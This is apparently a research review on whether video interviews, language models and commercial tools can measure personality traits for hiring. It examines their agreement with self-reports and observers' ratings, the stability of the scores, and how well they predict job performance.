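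These ratings also agreed much better with self-reports. The correlation was 0.42 for extraversion and 0.41 for conscientiousness, but only 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.22 for honesty-humility. Better training and rating scales probably contributed to the rise for conscientiousness, from 0.09 in the earlier study. But participants also had to think of times when their work or workspace was not very organised, and then answer the question "How typical is that of you?", which is very close to a questionnaire item. The raters therefore heard a spoken self-report, which would help explain why their ratings resembled the written one.

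This is a drawback in a real application. The participants received £10 whatever they said, so they lost nothing by admitting to a messy desk. An applicant who wants the job can slant her spoken answers just as she could slant a questionnaire. If she exaggerates in both, the rating and the self-report will still agree, but both will be wrong. The more directly an interview asks about a trait, the easier it is to fake the answer, which is the problem video interviews were supposed to avoid.

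### The 2025 challenge

*Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a competition based on the dataset. Teams trained models on part of the data, then predicted the scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, that trained raters had given to people whose scores the teams had not seen. The winner was the team with the lowest mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

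*Traits Run Deep* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) won with an error of 0.123. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the error of a model that gives everyone the average score. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues ran on the dataset, two different models that used only the picture matched each other's error exactly on every trait, with an average of 0.214. This would happen if both had learned nothing and predicted the average for everyone. If so, the winning system explained about 43% of the variation in the raters' scores, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.65. That is a clear improvement on the 0.40 from Hickman and colleagues, although the questions and the raters had improved as well as the software.

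The best model in the benchmark that used only the transcript had an error of 0.125, nearly the same as the winner's. With questions like these, the voice and the face added very little to the words. An employer worried about facial analysis could therefore leave it out and lose almost no accuracy. The winning team also gave its system each person's age, gender, education and work experience, so its scores did not come from the interview alone. Using those details may improve accuracy in a competition, but it would raise questions of fairness in hiring.

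For 2026, the organisers of the AVI Challenge kept the same interviews but had teams predict self-reports, which the organisers call "true personality". The winning entry, *Traits Run Deeper* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), had an error of 0.278, and the next two teams came within 0.0003 of it. Self-reports may vary more from person to person than a panel's averaged ratings, so the larger error doesn't necessarily mean that the new models were worse. The close finish suggests that the leading teams had reached about the limit of what their methods could get from these recordings.

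The name "true personality" is misleading for self-reports, which contain flattering errors even when nobody has a reason to lie. The same organisers used trained observers' ratings as the correct answer one year and self-reports the next. Because agreement between the two is 0.42 or less, this switch largely changes who counts as conscientious or agreeable.

### Personality from 15 seconds of video

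Much of the earlier research used a label with an even weaker link to the trait. In 2016, Ponce-López and colleagues released ChaLearn First Impressions, a set of 10,000 clips from YouTube videos, each 15 seconds long. People on a crowdsourcing website, who had no training in personality assessment, judged the person in each clip using one pair of adjectives for each trait, such as "friendly" and "reserved" for extraversion. Researchers call the result apparent personality, meaning how someone comes across to strangers.

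Models can reproduce these impressions well. Among the earlier results that Hickman and colleagues collected, the best on the clips explained 54% of the variation in apparent conscientiousness, more than for any other trait. That is a correlation of about 0.73. Hickman and colleagues' own models, which had several minutes of relevant answers, reached 0.42. In another study, of 939 video CVs from YouTube, the models explained only 3% of the variation in rated conscientiousness.

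Nobody can demonstrate reliability in 15 seconds. Viewers can see a tidy room, a smart shirt or a pair of glasses, or hear a steady voice, and those who share the same stereotypes will draw the same conclusions. Their agreement gives the software a consistent pattern to learn, so a model may be most accurate where the label depends most on appearances. If a supplier reports high accuracy for conscientiousness without explaining where the labels came from, the employer has very little basis for judging the software.

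Apparent personality is a legitimate subject of study, and it could be relevant to a few jobs where first impressions are part of the work, such as presenting short promotional videos. But it is a mistake to drop the word "apparent" and present the score as a measure of how the person usually behaves.

### Does agreement with interviewers mean that the model measures the trait?

Trained raters who watch a whole interview have much better evidence than viewers of a short clip, but their ratings may still be poor measures of the trait. In the study by Hickman and colleagues, self-reports and interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness correlated at only 0.09, so it matters a lot which one is used as the label. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation between the measures equals the product of their correlations with the trait itself. As a rough estimate, if self-reports and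 interviewers' ratings were equally good measures, each would correlate at only 0.3 with conscientiousness, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Self-reports probably measure conscientiousness better than the interviewers' ratings do. Self-reported conscientiousness predicts job performance to some extent and tends to agree with ratings by friends and family. If self-reports correlate at 0.7 with the trait, the interviewers' ratings correlate with it at only about 0.13. A model that matches those ratings at 0.42, and is related to the trait only through them, would then correlate with conscientiousness at about 0.05. If instead the interviewers were right and the applicants were wrong about themselves, self-reports would be nearly worthless, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

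The case for extraversion is better. Self-reports and interviewers' ratings of it correlated at 0.33. If both measure the trait equally well, each would correlate with it at about 0.57. A model that correlates with the interviewers' ratings at 0.65 would then correlate with extraversion itself at about 0.37. That relationship is real but modest, and extraversion matters in fewer jobs.

Conscientiousness should show up more in school grades, which depend on years of steady work, than in the score on a single verbal test. Self-reported conscientiousness followed this pattern in the two student samples, correlating at 0.22 and 0.25 with high school grades and at −0.01 and 0.06 with verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The interviewers' ratings correlated more strongly with verbal scores (0.17 and 0.19) than with grades (0.09 and 0.10). The interviewers seem to have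 partly mistaken being articulate for being conscientious. The models trained on their ratings gave higher scores for long words, which would reproduce that mistake.

This evidence is limited because the students reported their own grades and test scores, and someone who likes to see herself as hardworking may also remember her grades as better than they were. Self-reports predicted high school grades better than the interviewers' ratings did, but they had no such advantage for college grades, which correlated at 0.08 and 0.20 with self-reported conscientiousness and at 0.15 and 0.19 with the interviewers' ratings. So the interviewers probably picked up something useful, even if it was not mainly conscientiousness.

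Hickman and colleagues mention shared stereotypes as one possible reason their models carried over so well to new interviews. They also give the opposite argument, that a general good impression may be partly accurate. Desirable qualities tend to go together, so an interviewer who rates a person highly on everything may be right. This could justify some overlap between the traits in the interviewers' ratings, but not the much larger overlap that the software added when it scored the same people.

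Professional recruiters form general impressions too. In the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, recruiters watched the interviews and rated each participant's integrity, collegiality, social versatility, willingness to develop and overall suitability for the job. A principal components analysis found only one dimension behind all five ratings. The trained observers' trait ratings explained about 18 to 27% of the variation in the recruiters' scores, while self-reports explained only 3 to 11%. But the recruiters and observers had watched the same recordings, so anything that impressed both groups, such as a confident manner, would raise the correlation whether or not it reflected a trait. The difference therefore doesn't establish that observers' ratings are the better label for hiring. The study also did not measure job performance.

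A better test would compare the software's scores with ratings from people who know the applicant well and have never seen the recording. Neither Hickman and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues collected such ratings. If software trained on interviewers' ratings gave conscientiousness scores that correlated at 0.3 or 0.4 with the ratings of former colleagues, it would be hard to attribute the result to a good speaking voice or smart clothes. If the correlation were close to zero, the employer would know that the software was only imitating an interviewer's first impression.

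## Do large language models and commercial tools give accurate and stable trait scores?

An employer can paste an interview transcript into a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ask for a conscientiousness score, and get a number and a fluent explanation within seconds. Unlike software trained on interviewers' ratings, the model doesn't need hundreds of recordings that people have already watched and scored. Some companies also sell products that produce a personality profile from a CV or a LinkedIn page. Both kinds of tool are cheap and easy to use, so an employer may never test whether the scores are accurate, or whether the same applicant would get the same score twice.

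### How a prompt replaces training

The procedure in *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* is typical. The researchers had 685 people apply for a fictional management traineeship and record answers to eight questions, four about extraversion and four about conscientiousness. Speech recognition software transcribed the answers. The researchers then gave each transcript to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (released in 2022) and GPT-4 (2023). They instructed each model to act as a personality psychologist, rate the person from 1.0 to 5.0 on both traits as defined in the HEXACO personality model, and give reasons. The instructions also included which trait each question was about. The researchers used a separate session for each person so that one applicant's answers could not affect another's score.

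Researchers call this zero-shot scoring because the prompt contains no examples of scored interviews. The scores depend on whatever links between language and personality the model learned from its general training text.

For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional scoring model on the same interviews. It counted the 512 most common words, converted each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and learned from observers' ratings which of these features go with a high score. If the observers' ratings average 3.1, the trained model's scores will also average about 3.1. A zero-shot model has not been fitted to those ratings, so its average may differ. The trained model also returns the same score every time for the same text. A language model usually chooses at random among likely next words, so it may return 3.5 on one run and 4.0 on the next.

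### Agreement with observers

The first four rows of the table give the share of the variation in people's ratings that each of the three models explained. A figure below zero means the model's errors were larger than if it had given everyone the average score. The last four rows are correlations.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers' ratings, extraversion | 40% | 53% | 36% |
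| Observers' ratings, conscientiousness | 8% | 11% | 23% |
| Self-reports, extraversion | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Self-reports, conscientiousness | below 0 | below 0 | 3% |
| Same transcript scored twice, extraversion | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Same transcript scored twice, conscientiousness | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1 |
| New interview 7 to 24 months later, extraversion | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| New interview 7 to 24 months later, conscientiousness | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

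Although GPT-4 had no training on interviews, its 53% for extraversion corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.73 with the average of four trained observers. Its 11% for conscientiousness, the trait employers usually care about most, corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.33. The trained model did clearly better on that trait.

Much of this weakness came from the prompt. In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4 which facet each question was about, had it score the four facets of conscientiousness separately, and averaged the scores. The average explained about 41% of the variation in the observers' ratings. When the prompt left out the purpose of the questions, GPT-4's scores explained almost none. The gain is not surprising, because the facet prompt copied the observers' own procedure and averaging four ratings cancels some random error. But since the prompt matters this much,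 a customer can learn very little about a tool's accuracy from the name of its model. Using GPT-4 on the same transcripts, one supplier could produce useful estimates of observers' ratings and another could produce almost useless ones.

A later test by some of the same researchers gave a much worse result. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 646 mock interviews, zero-shot GPT-4 had a mean squared error of 0.638, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had 0.769. Giving everyone the average score would probably have produced an error of only about 0.214. The best text-only system was also a language model, but its developers had trained it further on labelled interviews.

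These errors don't show that GPT-4 ranked people badly, because squared error also penalises scores that are consistently too high. A model that ranked everyone perfectly but scored each person 0.65 points too high would have an error of 0.65², or 0.42, twice that of a model that learned nothing. An employer that only wants a ranking could ignore this kind of error, but one that rejects everyone below a fixed score could not. The benchmark doesn't include correlations, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's error came from scoring people too high. The interviews also had only one question about each trait, compared with four in the earlier ones.

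*Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models for text-based Personality Assessment* (2026) describes a design meant to correct this leniency. Several language models act as raters and another combines their judgements, though adding raters can't correct a mistake they all share. The models first place the applicant in a broad category for the trait, then choose a score within the normal range for that category. The design beat medium-sized open models such as Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, both from 2024, and did about as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the benchmark on the 646 interviews, its error was 0.359, which is much lower than GPT-4's but probably still higher than the error from giving everyone the average score.

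### Agreement with self-reports

Like trained models, language models agree less with people's ratings of themselves than with other people's ratings of them. In the study of 685 applicants, GPT-4's scores explained 18% of the variation in self-reported extraversion and none in self-reported conscientiousness. GPT-4 wasn't trained on either kind of rating, so training can't explain the gap.

The results are weaker still when the interview isn't about personality. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews with 555 American adults from studies of how people cope with difficult events. The interviewers asked about daily activities, a hard experience and recent good and bad events. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 Mini (released in April 2025), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) on the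 518 people who had also completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. No model exceeded 0.15 on any of the other four traits.

The questionnaire measured each trait roughly, with only two items, but this can't explain much of the shortfall. Even if half the variation in the self-reports were random error, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.25 to about 0.35.

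In a follow-up with the same interviews, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the questionnaire scores (*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*). They also fitted simple prediction formulas to numerical summaries of the transcripts. Every correlation stayed below 0.26, though more data might help, since about 500 interviews is not much for training a language model. Asking GPT-4.1 Mini to reason step by step before scoring made no useful difference either, with a correlation for conscientiousness of 0.24 with the reasoning and 0.25 without it.

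A chatbot that asks its own questions can direct the conversation towards the traits. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, four for each trait. One question was about an important thing the person had to get done that week and how it went. The chatbot asked follow-up questions until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A second language model then read all 20 conversations and scored the five traits. The correlations between these scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, and the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.42.

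These results are better than most, but 33 people are too few to estimate them precisely. The 95% range for conscientiousness runs from about 0.09 to 0.67. Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods "statistically equivalent" for three traits because the average scores did not differ significantly. With so few people, that is weak evidence that the averages are equal, and two methods with equal averages can still rank people differently. Everyone also talked to the chatbot before filling in the questionnaire, so some may have tried to keep their answers consistent. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes somewhat firmer support from a study in which GPT-4 interviewed 600 people about their personality. The best correlation with a standard measure was 0.44.

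People's unprompted accounts of their lives may be more revealing than interviews. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had commercial models score the Big Five from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 for symptoms of mental illness, from minutes of speech. Neither study resembles a job application, because research participants talking freely have no reason to hide a bad week, and several days of diary entries cover more situations than one interview.

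Whether training helps also seems to depend on the material. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* used a large sample of answers to questions written to assess personality. Agreement with self-reports rose as the researchers tailored the scoring more closely to the task, and was lowest for zero-shot language models. A supplier with thousands of answers to its own questions therefore has good reason to train a model on them.

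### Will the same transcript get the same score again?

In the study of 685 applicants, GPT-4 scored each transcript twice, and the two conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.61. At that correlation, only about 71 of every 100 applicants in the top half on the first run would be in the top half on the second, even though the transcripts were identical. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was 0.48. An ordinary questionnaire gives more stable scores than this, even when people retake it on another day.

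A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it made GPT-4's scores more stable but less accurate. At every setting below the standard one, GPT-4's scores explained none of the variation in observers' conscientiousness ratings. Even the lowest setting doesn't guarantee identical answers.

A better remedy is to score each transcript several times and average the results. If single scores correlate at r, the averages of k runs correlate at:

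k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.61 and five runs, this gives a reliability of 0.89. Averaging costs very little, so employers have no good excuse for rejecting people based on a single run. But it can improve accuracy only to a limited extent. Removing all random variation would multiply the score's correlation with any outside measure by at most 1/√0.61, or 1.28. If a single score correlates at 0.2 with a person's real conscientiousness, the average of a thousand would reach about 0.26.

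Zhu and colleagues report much higher stability. They ran GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, three times on 50 of their transcripts. The average of the three runs had a reliability ranging from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. But by the same formula, a single agreeableness score would have a reliability of about 0.59, close to GPT-4's figure for conscientiousness.

High stability also doesn't show that ratings are accurate. GPT-4's ratings of the 685 applicants' interview performance had a correlation of 0.83 between runs, making them more consistent than its trait ratings. Yet they explained none of the variation in professional recruiters' ratings of the same interviews. In simulations of hiring fewer than ten people, under 10% of GPT-4's choices matched the recruiters'.

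### Nine newer models

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) audited nine models in March 2026: three versions of GPT-5.4, three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and three from the Gemini 3 and 3.1 series. The models scored the quality of interview answers, not traits, so the audit is only indirect evidence about personality scoring. The answers were popular examples from a public collection for job seekers, one for each of ten common questions. Each model rated them between 10 and 50 times on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", with randomness set as low as possible.

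Reliability between runs ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. Only GPT-5.4-pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached the audit's minimum of 0.75. The cheaper models, which a company scoring thousands of applicants might prefer, did worst.

The low figures are partly due to the choice of answers. Reliability compares random variation in a model's ratings with real differences between the answers, and ten polished answers may not differ much. GPT-5.4-mini usually repeated its rating of an answer, but its reliability was only 0.34 because it rated nearly all the answers the same. The audit also treats it as a failure that 77% of all ratings were "Leaning Hire" and none were "No Hire", but those ratings could be reasonable for ten decent answers. A fairer test would include terrible and outstanding answers.

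Disagreement between versions of the same product is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4-pro rated the example answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them "Leaning Hire" every time. GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.4-pro's rankings of the ten answers correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31. Some other families were more consistent, with correlations of 0.94 between two Gemini models and 0.89 between two Claude models. But if a supplier switches versions during a recruitment round, early and late applicants may face different standards, and the employer would have to rescore the early applicants to compare them fairly.

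### Two commercial products

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues report the most detailed independent test of commercial personality software. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which use machine learning to infer personality from a CV or LinkedIn profile. Both let employers rank candidates by how well they match an ideal profile. The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions and submitted documents from 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University.

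Humantic AI gave scores for the Big Five and for DiSC, a set of four workplace styles called dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Crystal gave only DiSC scores, so its results are better evidence about inferring personality from documents than about the Big Five. It also reported the four scores as percentages that add up to 100, which creates the same problem as the fixed totals of the simplest forced-choice tests. DiSC's publisher advises against using it to screen applicants.

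Rhea and colleagues changed something that should not affect the students' scores and checked whether the scores stayed the same. They could do this without knowing the students' real personalities. They required a correlation of at least 0.90, a common standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

When the researchers resubmitted an identical file, Crystal's scores didn't change at all, even a month later, and Humantic AI's correlated above 0.95. But Crystal's scores changed when the researchers submitted the same CV as plain text instead of a PDF. The correlations between formats were 0.82 for dominance, 0.83 for influence, and just over 0.90 for the other two traits. For two students, steadiness was about 30 with one format and about 60 with the other, and for two more the difference went the opposite way. In a similar test comparing PDF with Word files, Humantic AI's scores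 had correlations of at least 0.98.

Both products' scores were very unstable when the source changed. Crystal's scores from a student's CV and LinkedIn profile correlated at between 0.23 and 0.53, though the researchers had scored both on the same day. For Humantic AI, the cleanest comparison is among the 27 students whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn, where correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30. These figures are rough because the sample is so small, but they are far below 0.90. An employer could still rank one applicant by her CV and another by his LinkedIn profile in the same list.

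Adding a LinkedIn link to an otherwise unchanged CV greatly changed Humantic AI's scores. Extraversion scores with and without the link correlated at 0.08, so of 100 people who scored in the top half without the link, about 52 would still do so with it. The researchers ran the two versions four months apart, but the delay is unlikely to explain the change because Humantic AI's scores barely moved over a month in their other test. The software seems to have ignored the CV and scored the LinkedIn profile instead.

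After Humantic AI processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it returned the same profile for any later document with that address, even one that was otherwise blank. In one case, it linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. An applicant whose email address was mislinked in this way could receive a score based on another person's career.

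Humantic AI advertised 80 to 100% accuracy, and Crystal 80%, based partly on users' own ratings. Neither company explained how it calculated its figure, and a percentage means little unless the company says what counts as a correct score. Users' ratings are also poor evidence of accuracy. The 33 people in the study by Matšenas and colleagues rated both their chatbot profile and their questionnaire profile about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, although the two profiles often disagreed.

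The audit is five years old and used a narrow group of students, and both products may have changed since. But the inconsistent CV scores in Privacy International's 2026 report show that the general problem remains.

Employers can also test a tool by submitting something it should reject. The journalist Hilke Schellmann, who also worked on the audit, tried this with an automated phone interview. Rhea and colleagues recount that she spoke only German or Chinese, and the software still gave her a score for competence in English. That score was for language ability, not personality, but the test works for any product. If a tool returns a normal-looking conscientiousness score for a recipe read aloud, the employer learns that it can produce scores without any relevant evidence.

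### What a stronger model could improve

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The studies of trait scoring used models released between 2022 and 2025, and even the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026 used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 as its general-purpose models. The studies' poor results are weak evidence about the scores an employer could get today.

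Stronger models should reduce several of the faults. GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 and agreed better with observers on both traits. A newer model would probably follow a detailed scoring guide more closely and might need less help to recognise signs of conscientiousness. Developers can already correct generous scoring by comparing the scores with a sample of human ratings, and they can remove most of the random variation by averaging runs. They can also make a tool read PDF and text files in the same way through ordinary software engineering, without a better model.

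The labels impose a separate limit on accuracy. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, observers' ratings of conscientiousness correlated at only 0.41 with self-reports, so a model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would have the same correlation. To exceed it, the model would have to depart from the observers' judgement, and its developers would then need other evidence that it was right.

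The limited information in the interview itself may be the hardest problem to overcome. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, scores based on the first 100 words of an interview were almost useless, with correlations mostly below 0.06. Using the first 1,000 words raised the best correlations to about 0.22, but the full transcripts, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, did no better. Hearing more about an applicant's difficult year may reveal little more about whether she keeps her files in order. Better questions can help, as the guided conversations suggest, but a transcript alone can't show whether an applicant who says she always finishes her work early is telling the truth.

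A supplier that uses a current model could measure much of this cheaply, because the code and data from the study of 685 applicants are public, as are those from Zhang and colleagues. The supplier could run its own system on those interviews twice, a week apart, and show customers how closely its scores agree with the observers' ratings and the applicants' questionnaires, and how closely the two runs agree.

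## Do automated trait scores predict how people do at work?

Even if those checks show that a supplier's scores agree well with observers' ratings and hardly change from one run to the next, an employer still won't know whether high scorers do better work. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, similarly argues that a hiring recommendation's agreement with human raters doesn't by itself show that the candidate's answers justify it. Someone has to compare the trait scores with later job performance, and few researchers have done so.

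### What follows from agreement with a trait

Without that comparison, a supplier can only reason through the trait, as in the earlier call-centre example. Hickman and colleagues' interviewer-trained models had an average correlation of 0.40 with interviewers' ratings, and conscientiousness has a correlation of about 0.21 with performance. If the trait is the only link between the score and performance, the two correlations multiply:

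0.40 × 0.21 = 0.084

Someone in the top half on such a score would have about a 53% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. Even this estimate is generous, because the 0.40 describes agreement with interviewers and the 0.21 comes mostly from questionnaires, and interviewers and questionnaires hardly agree on conscientiousness.

The product also depends on the assumption that the trait is the only link. A score that correlates 0.40 with a trait consists mostly of other things, and these may have their own relationship with performance. If u is the correlation between performance and the part of the score that is unrelated to the trait, then:

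Correlation of score with performance = 0.40 × 0.21 + √(1 − 0.40²) × u

| u | Score's correlation with performance | Chance that a top-half scorer is a top-half performer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.10 | 47% |
| −0.10 | −0.01 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 59% |

In a call centre, u might be positive because the software gives higher scores for clear speech. For someone who checks contracts alone all day, it might be negative because the software gives higher scores for talkativeness. The figure of 0.08 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum. The two known correlations mathematically allow the third to be anywhere from −0.81 to 0.98, though values near those extremes are unlikely. The 0.08 figure can't prove a critic's claim that a score is useless or justify a supplier's promise of even a small benefit.

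### Practice models and real applicants

*Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data* (Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues, 2024) applied models trained on practice interviews to people interviewing for real jobs. The models used only the applicants' words and had learned from interviewers' ratings.

The first of two studies covered 107 applicants and compared the software's scores with ratings from the interviewers, the applicants and the applicants' references. The scores were closest to the interviewers' ratings. This is close to the missing test against ratings from people who know the applicant well, and the result is discouraging, though applicants presumably choose references who will praise them. The scores and the interviewers' ratings also had much the same relationship to the applicants' hireability. Hireability is a judgement of how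 attractive someone is as a candidate, so this isn't evidence about performance. If interviewers like talkative people, software that imitates interviewers will favour the same people, whether or not they work well. All the scores except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant spoke.

For the second study, Stevenor and colleagues obtained supervisors' later ratings of job performance, the outcome employers most want to predict. The software's scores had weak to moderate correlations with these ratings, and none was statistically significant. But the study had only 25 people, too few to show whether the scores are useful. In a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the software predicted performance as well as a conscientiousness questionnaire does, with a true correlation of 0.21, a study of this size would have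 only about one chance in six of detecting it.

### Interviews by chatbot

For *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (2023), Fan, Sun and colleagues had 1,444 American undergraduates talk to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and complete a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Software extracted features of each student's text, and a learning algorithm used them to predict the questionnaire scores. In the test sample, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.48 on average, which is high compared with most results from video interviews. The predicted scores for different traits also correlated with each other at 0.35 on average, so the software only partly distinguished between the traits.

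For 407 of the students, the researchers obtained grades from the university registrar and asked the students' peers to rate how well they had adjusted to college. The software's scores predicted these outcomes only weakly, though in some analyses they added some predictive power to the questionnaire scores. It helps that neither the students themselves nor any employer supplied the outcomes, but grades and adjustment to college aren't job performance. The meta-analyses of academic and job performance showed that good students and good employees differ in their traits.

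Hickman and colleagues' video models have similar support. According to SIOP's summary, the models' scores were related to academic performance and often improved on predictions from self-reports and interviewers' ratings, though verbal ability may explain some of these results.

Liu's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Assessing Personality through a Chatbot-based Structured Interview*, used a better outcome measure. Its chatbot asked questions aimed at particular traits in the workplace. Liu trained two sets of models on the answers of 1,043 employees, one with self-reports as labels and the other with interviewers' ratings, and then applied both to 74 full-time managers. Their supervisors rated how well the managers did their main tasks, how much they helped beyond their duties, and how often they behaved in ways that harmed the organisation.

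Scores from models trained on the whole interview agreed well with the trait measures but had practically no correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Models trained only on answers to the questions about each trait were much better at separating the traits, but still predicted the ratings only weakly. With 74 people, the margin of error around a correlation of zero is about 0.23 in either direction, so the whole-interview result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.08 or even 0.21.

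### The gain over self-reports

Sylvara, Wang and colleagues report more encouraging results in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*. They point out that earlier chatbots, including the one Fan and colleagues used, asked people for their life stories, and that such interviews can cover childhood memories and political values, which an employer shouldn't ask about. Their chatbot asked 15 questions about past behaviour at work, three for each trait. The participants, 130 students and 88 working adults, typed their answers.

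Three trained people rated every answer against descriptions of weak and strong answers. One model was trained to reproduce their ratings from numerical summaries of the text. A second model, Llama 3.1, scored the answers using the same descriptions as the human raters, without any example ratings. Llama's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.68 for the students and 0.73 for the workers, slightly higher than the first model's.

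The researchers then tested whether either kind of score improved predictions made from self-reported traits. The clearest gains were for citizenship behaviour (helping colleagues and otherwise going beyond one's duties). Among the workers, the trained model's agreeableness scores explained an extra 10% of the variation, and its conscientiousness and openness scores an extra 8% each. The trained model added nothing significant among the students. Llama's agreeableness scores added 4% for the students and 8% for the workers. Neither kind of score significantly improved predictions of job performance for any trait in either group.

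The study made 120 such comparisons, across five traits, six outcomes, two groups and two scoring methods. About 20 were significant, when about six would be expected by chance. Some of the associations are probably real, but the results differ so much between the two groups that an employer would have little basis for choosing which scores to use.

The larger problem is that participants reported every outcome themselves. Someone who likes to think of herself as helpful may tell the chatbot about helping a colleague and then report on a questionnaire that she often helps colleagues. Controlling for self-reported traits removes some of this overlap, but perhaps not all. One item also asked students how often they had helped new employees settle in, although the researchers didn't expect them to have jobs. The measure of job performance consisted of three statements such as "I am very competent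 at what I do", so the scores' failure to predict it is weak evidence of how well they would predict a supervisor's opinion.

Sylvara and colleagues may have been able to run a better test using the earlier Swiss study from which they took their questions. In that study, 203 working adults had a practice interview with trained interviewers and gave contact details so that their supervisors could rate them. The interviewers' trait ratings added to predictions from self-reports and a verbal ability test. Sylvara and colleagues used the interview transcripts to develop their scoring, but left this group out of their tests of prediction.

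People typed only 48 words per question, compared with 166 in the spoken Swiss interviews. Short answers make low scores hard to interpret. *When AI Should Not Decide* distinguishes failing to demonstrate competence from demonstrating poor practice, and the same distinction applies to traits. An applicant who doesn't mention planning in a 48-word answer may be disorganised, or she may have written little because she dislikes typing.

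*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* tested the method in a real hiring process, with one open question for each facet. The chatbot's scores agreed reasonably well with a questionnaire for extraversion and conscientiousness, but not for the other three traits. They were less affected than questionnaire scores by people's wish to look good, but they did not significantly predict real-world outcomes, which limits their value to an employer.

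### CVs and short written answers

*Machine learning in recruiting* (Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample, 8,313 real applicants from an Australian recruitment platform that places students in part-time jobs. Most had uploaded a CV. All had completed a 20-item personality questionnaire and answered a question about something they would like to learn, in about 95 words on average.

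The researchers converted the text into 694 features, including common phrases, topics and categories of words. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the questionnaire scores. The average correlation between predicted and self-reported traits was 0.25. This is better than recruiters managed in earlier studies, but the predictions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in self-reports. If a conscientiousness score this accurate were related to performance only through the trait, it would correlate with performance at about 0.05 (0.25 × 0.21), and someone who scored in the top half would have about a 52% chance of performing in the top half. Applicants completed the questionnaire as part of an application, so the model may also have learned to predict some of their exaggeration.

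The study tested the software's trait scores against applicants' vocational interests, not their job performance. On the platform, 3,469 of the applicants had ticked the fields that interested them from a list of eight that included accounting, marketing and programming. The scores predicted these choices as well as self-reported traits did, and sometimes better.

A score that reflects so little of the self-report can probably predict the same interests because a CV contains direct evidence of them. A student who has taken accounting courses and worked for a bookkeeper will probably tick "accounting", and if the model has linked those words with conscientiousness, conscientiousness will seem to predict an interest in accounting. In the formula above, u stands for this extra information. It is useful for suggesting jobs to people, which is what Grunenberg and colleagues mainly propose, and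 employers' preferences can't have produced it, since the applicants chose the fields themselves. But it gives an employer no reason to think that high scorers will do an accounting job better than other people who want one, and an employer that needs to know applicants' interests can ask them.

### Photographs and careers

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, used LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who graduated from American MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023. An existing algorithm, trained on photographs and questionnaires from 128,453 people, estimated each graduate's Big Five traits from a single picture. In an earlier validation sample, the algorithm's estimates correlated with self-reports at between 0.14 and 0.36.

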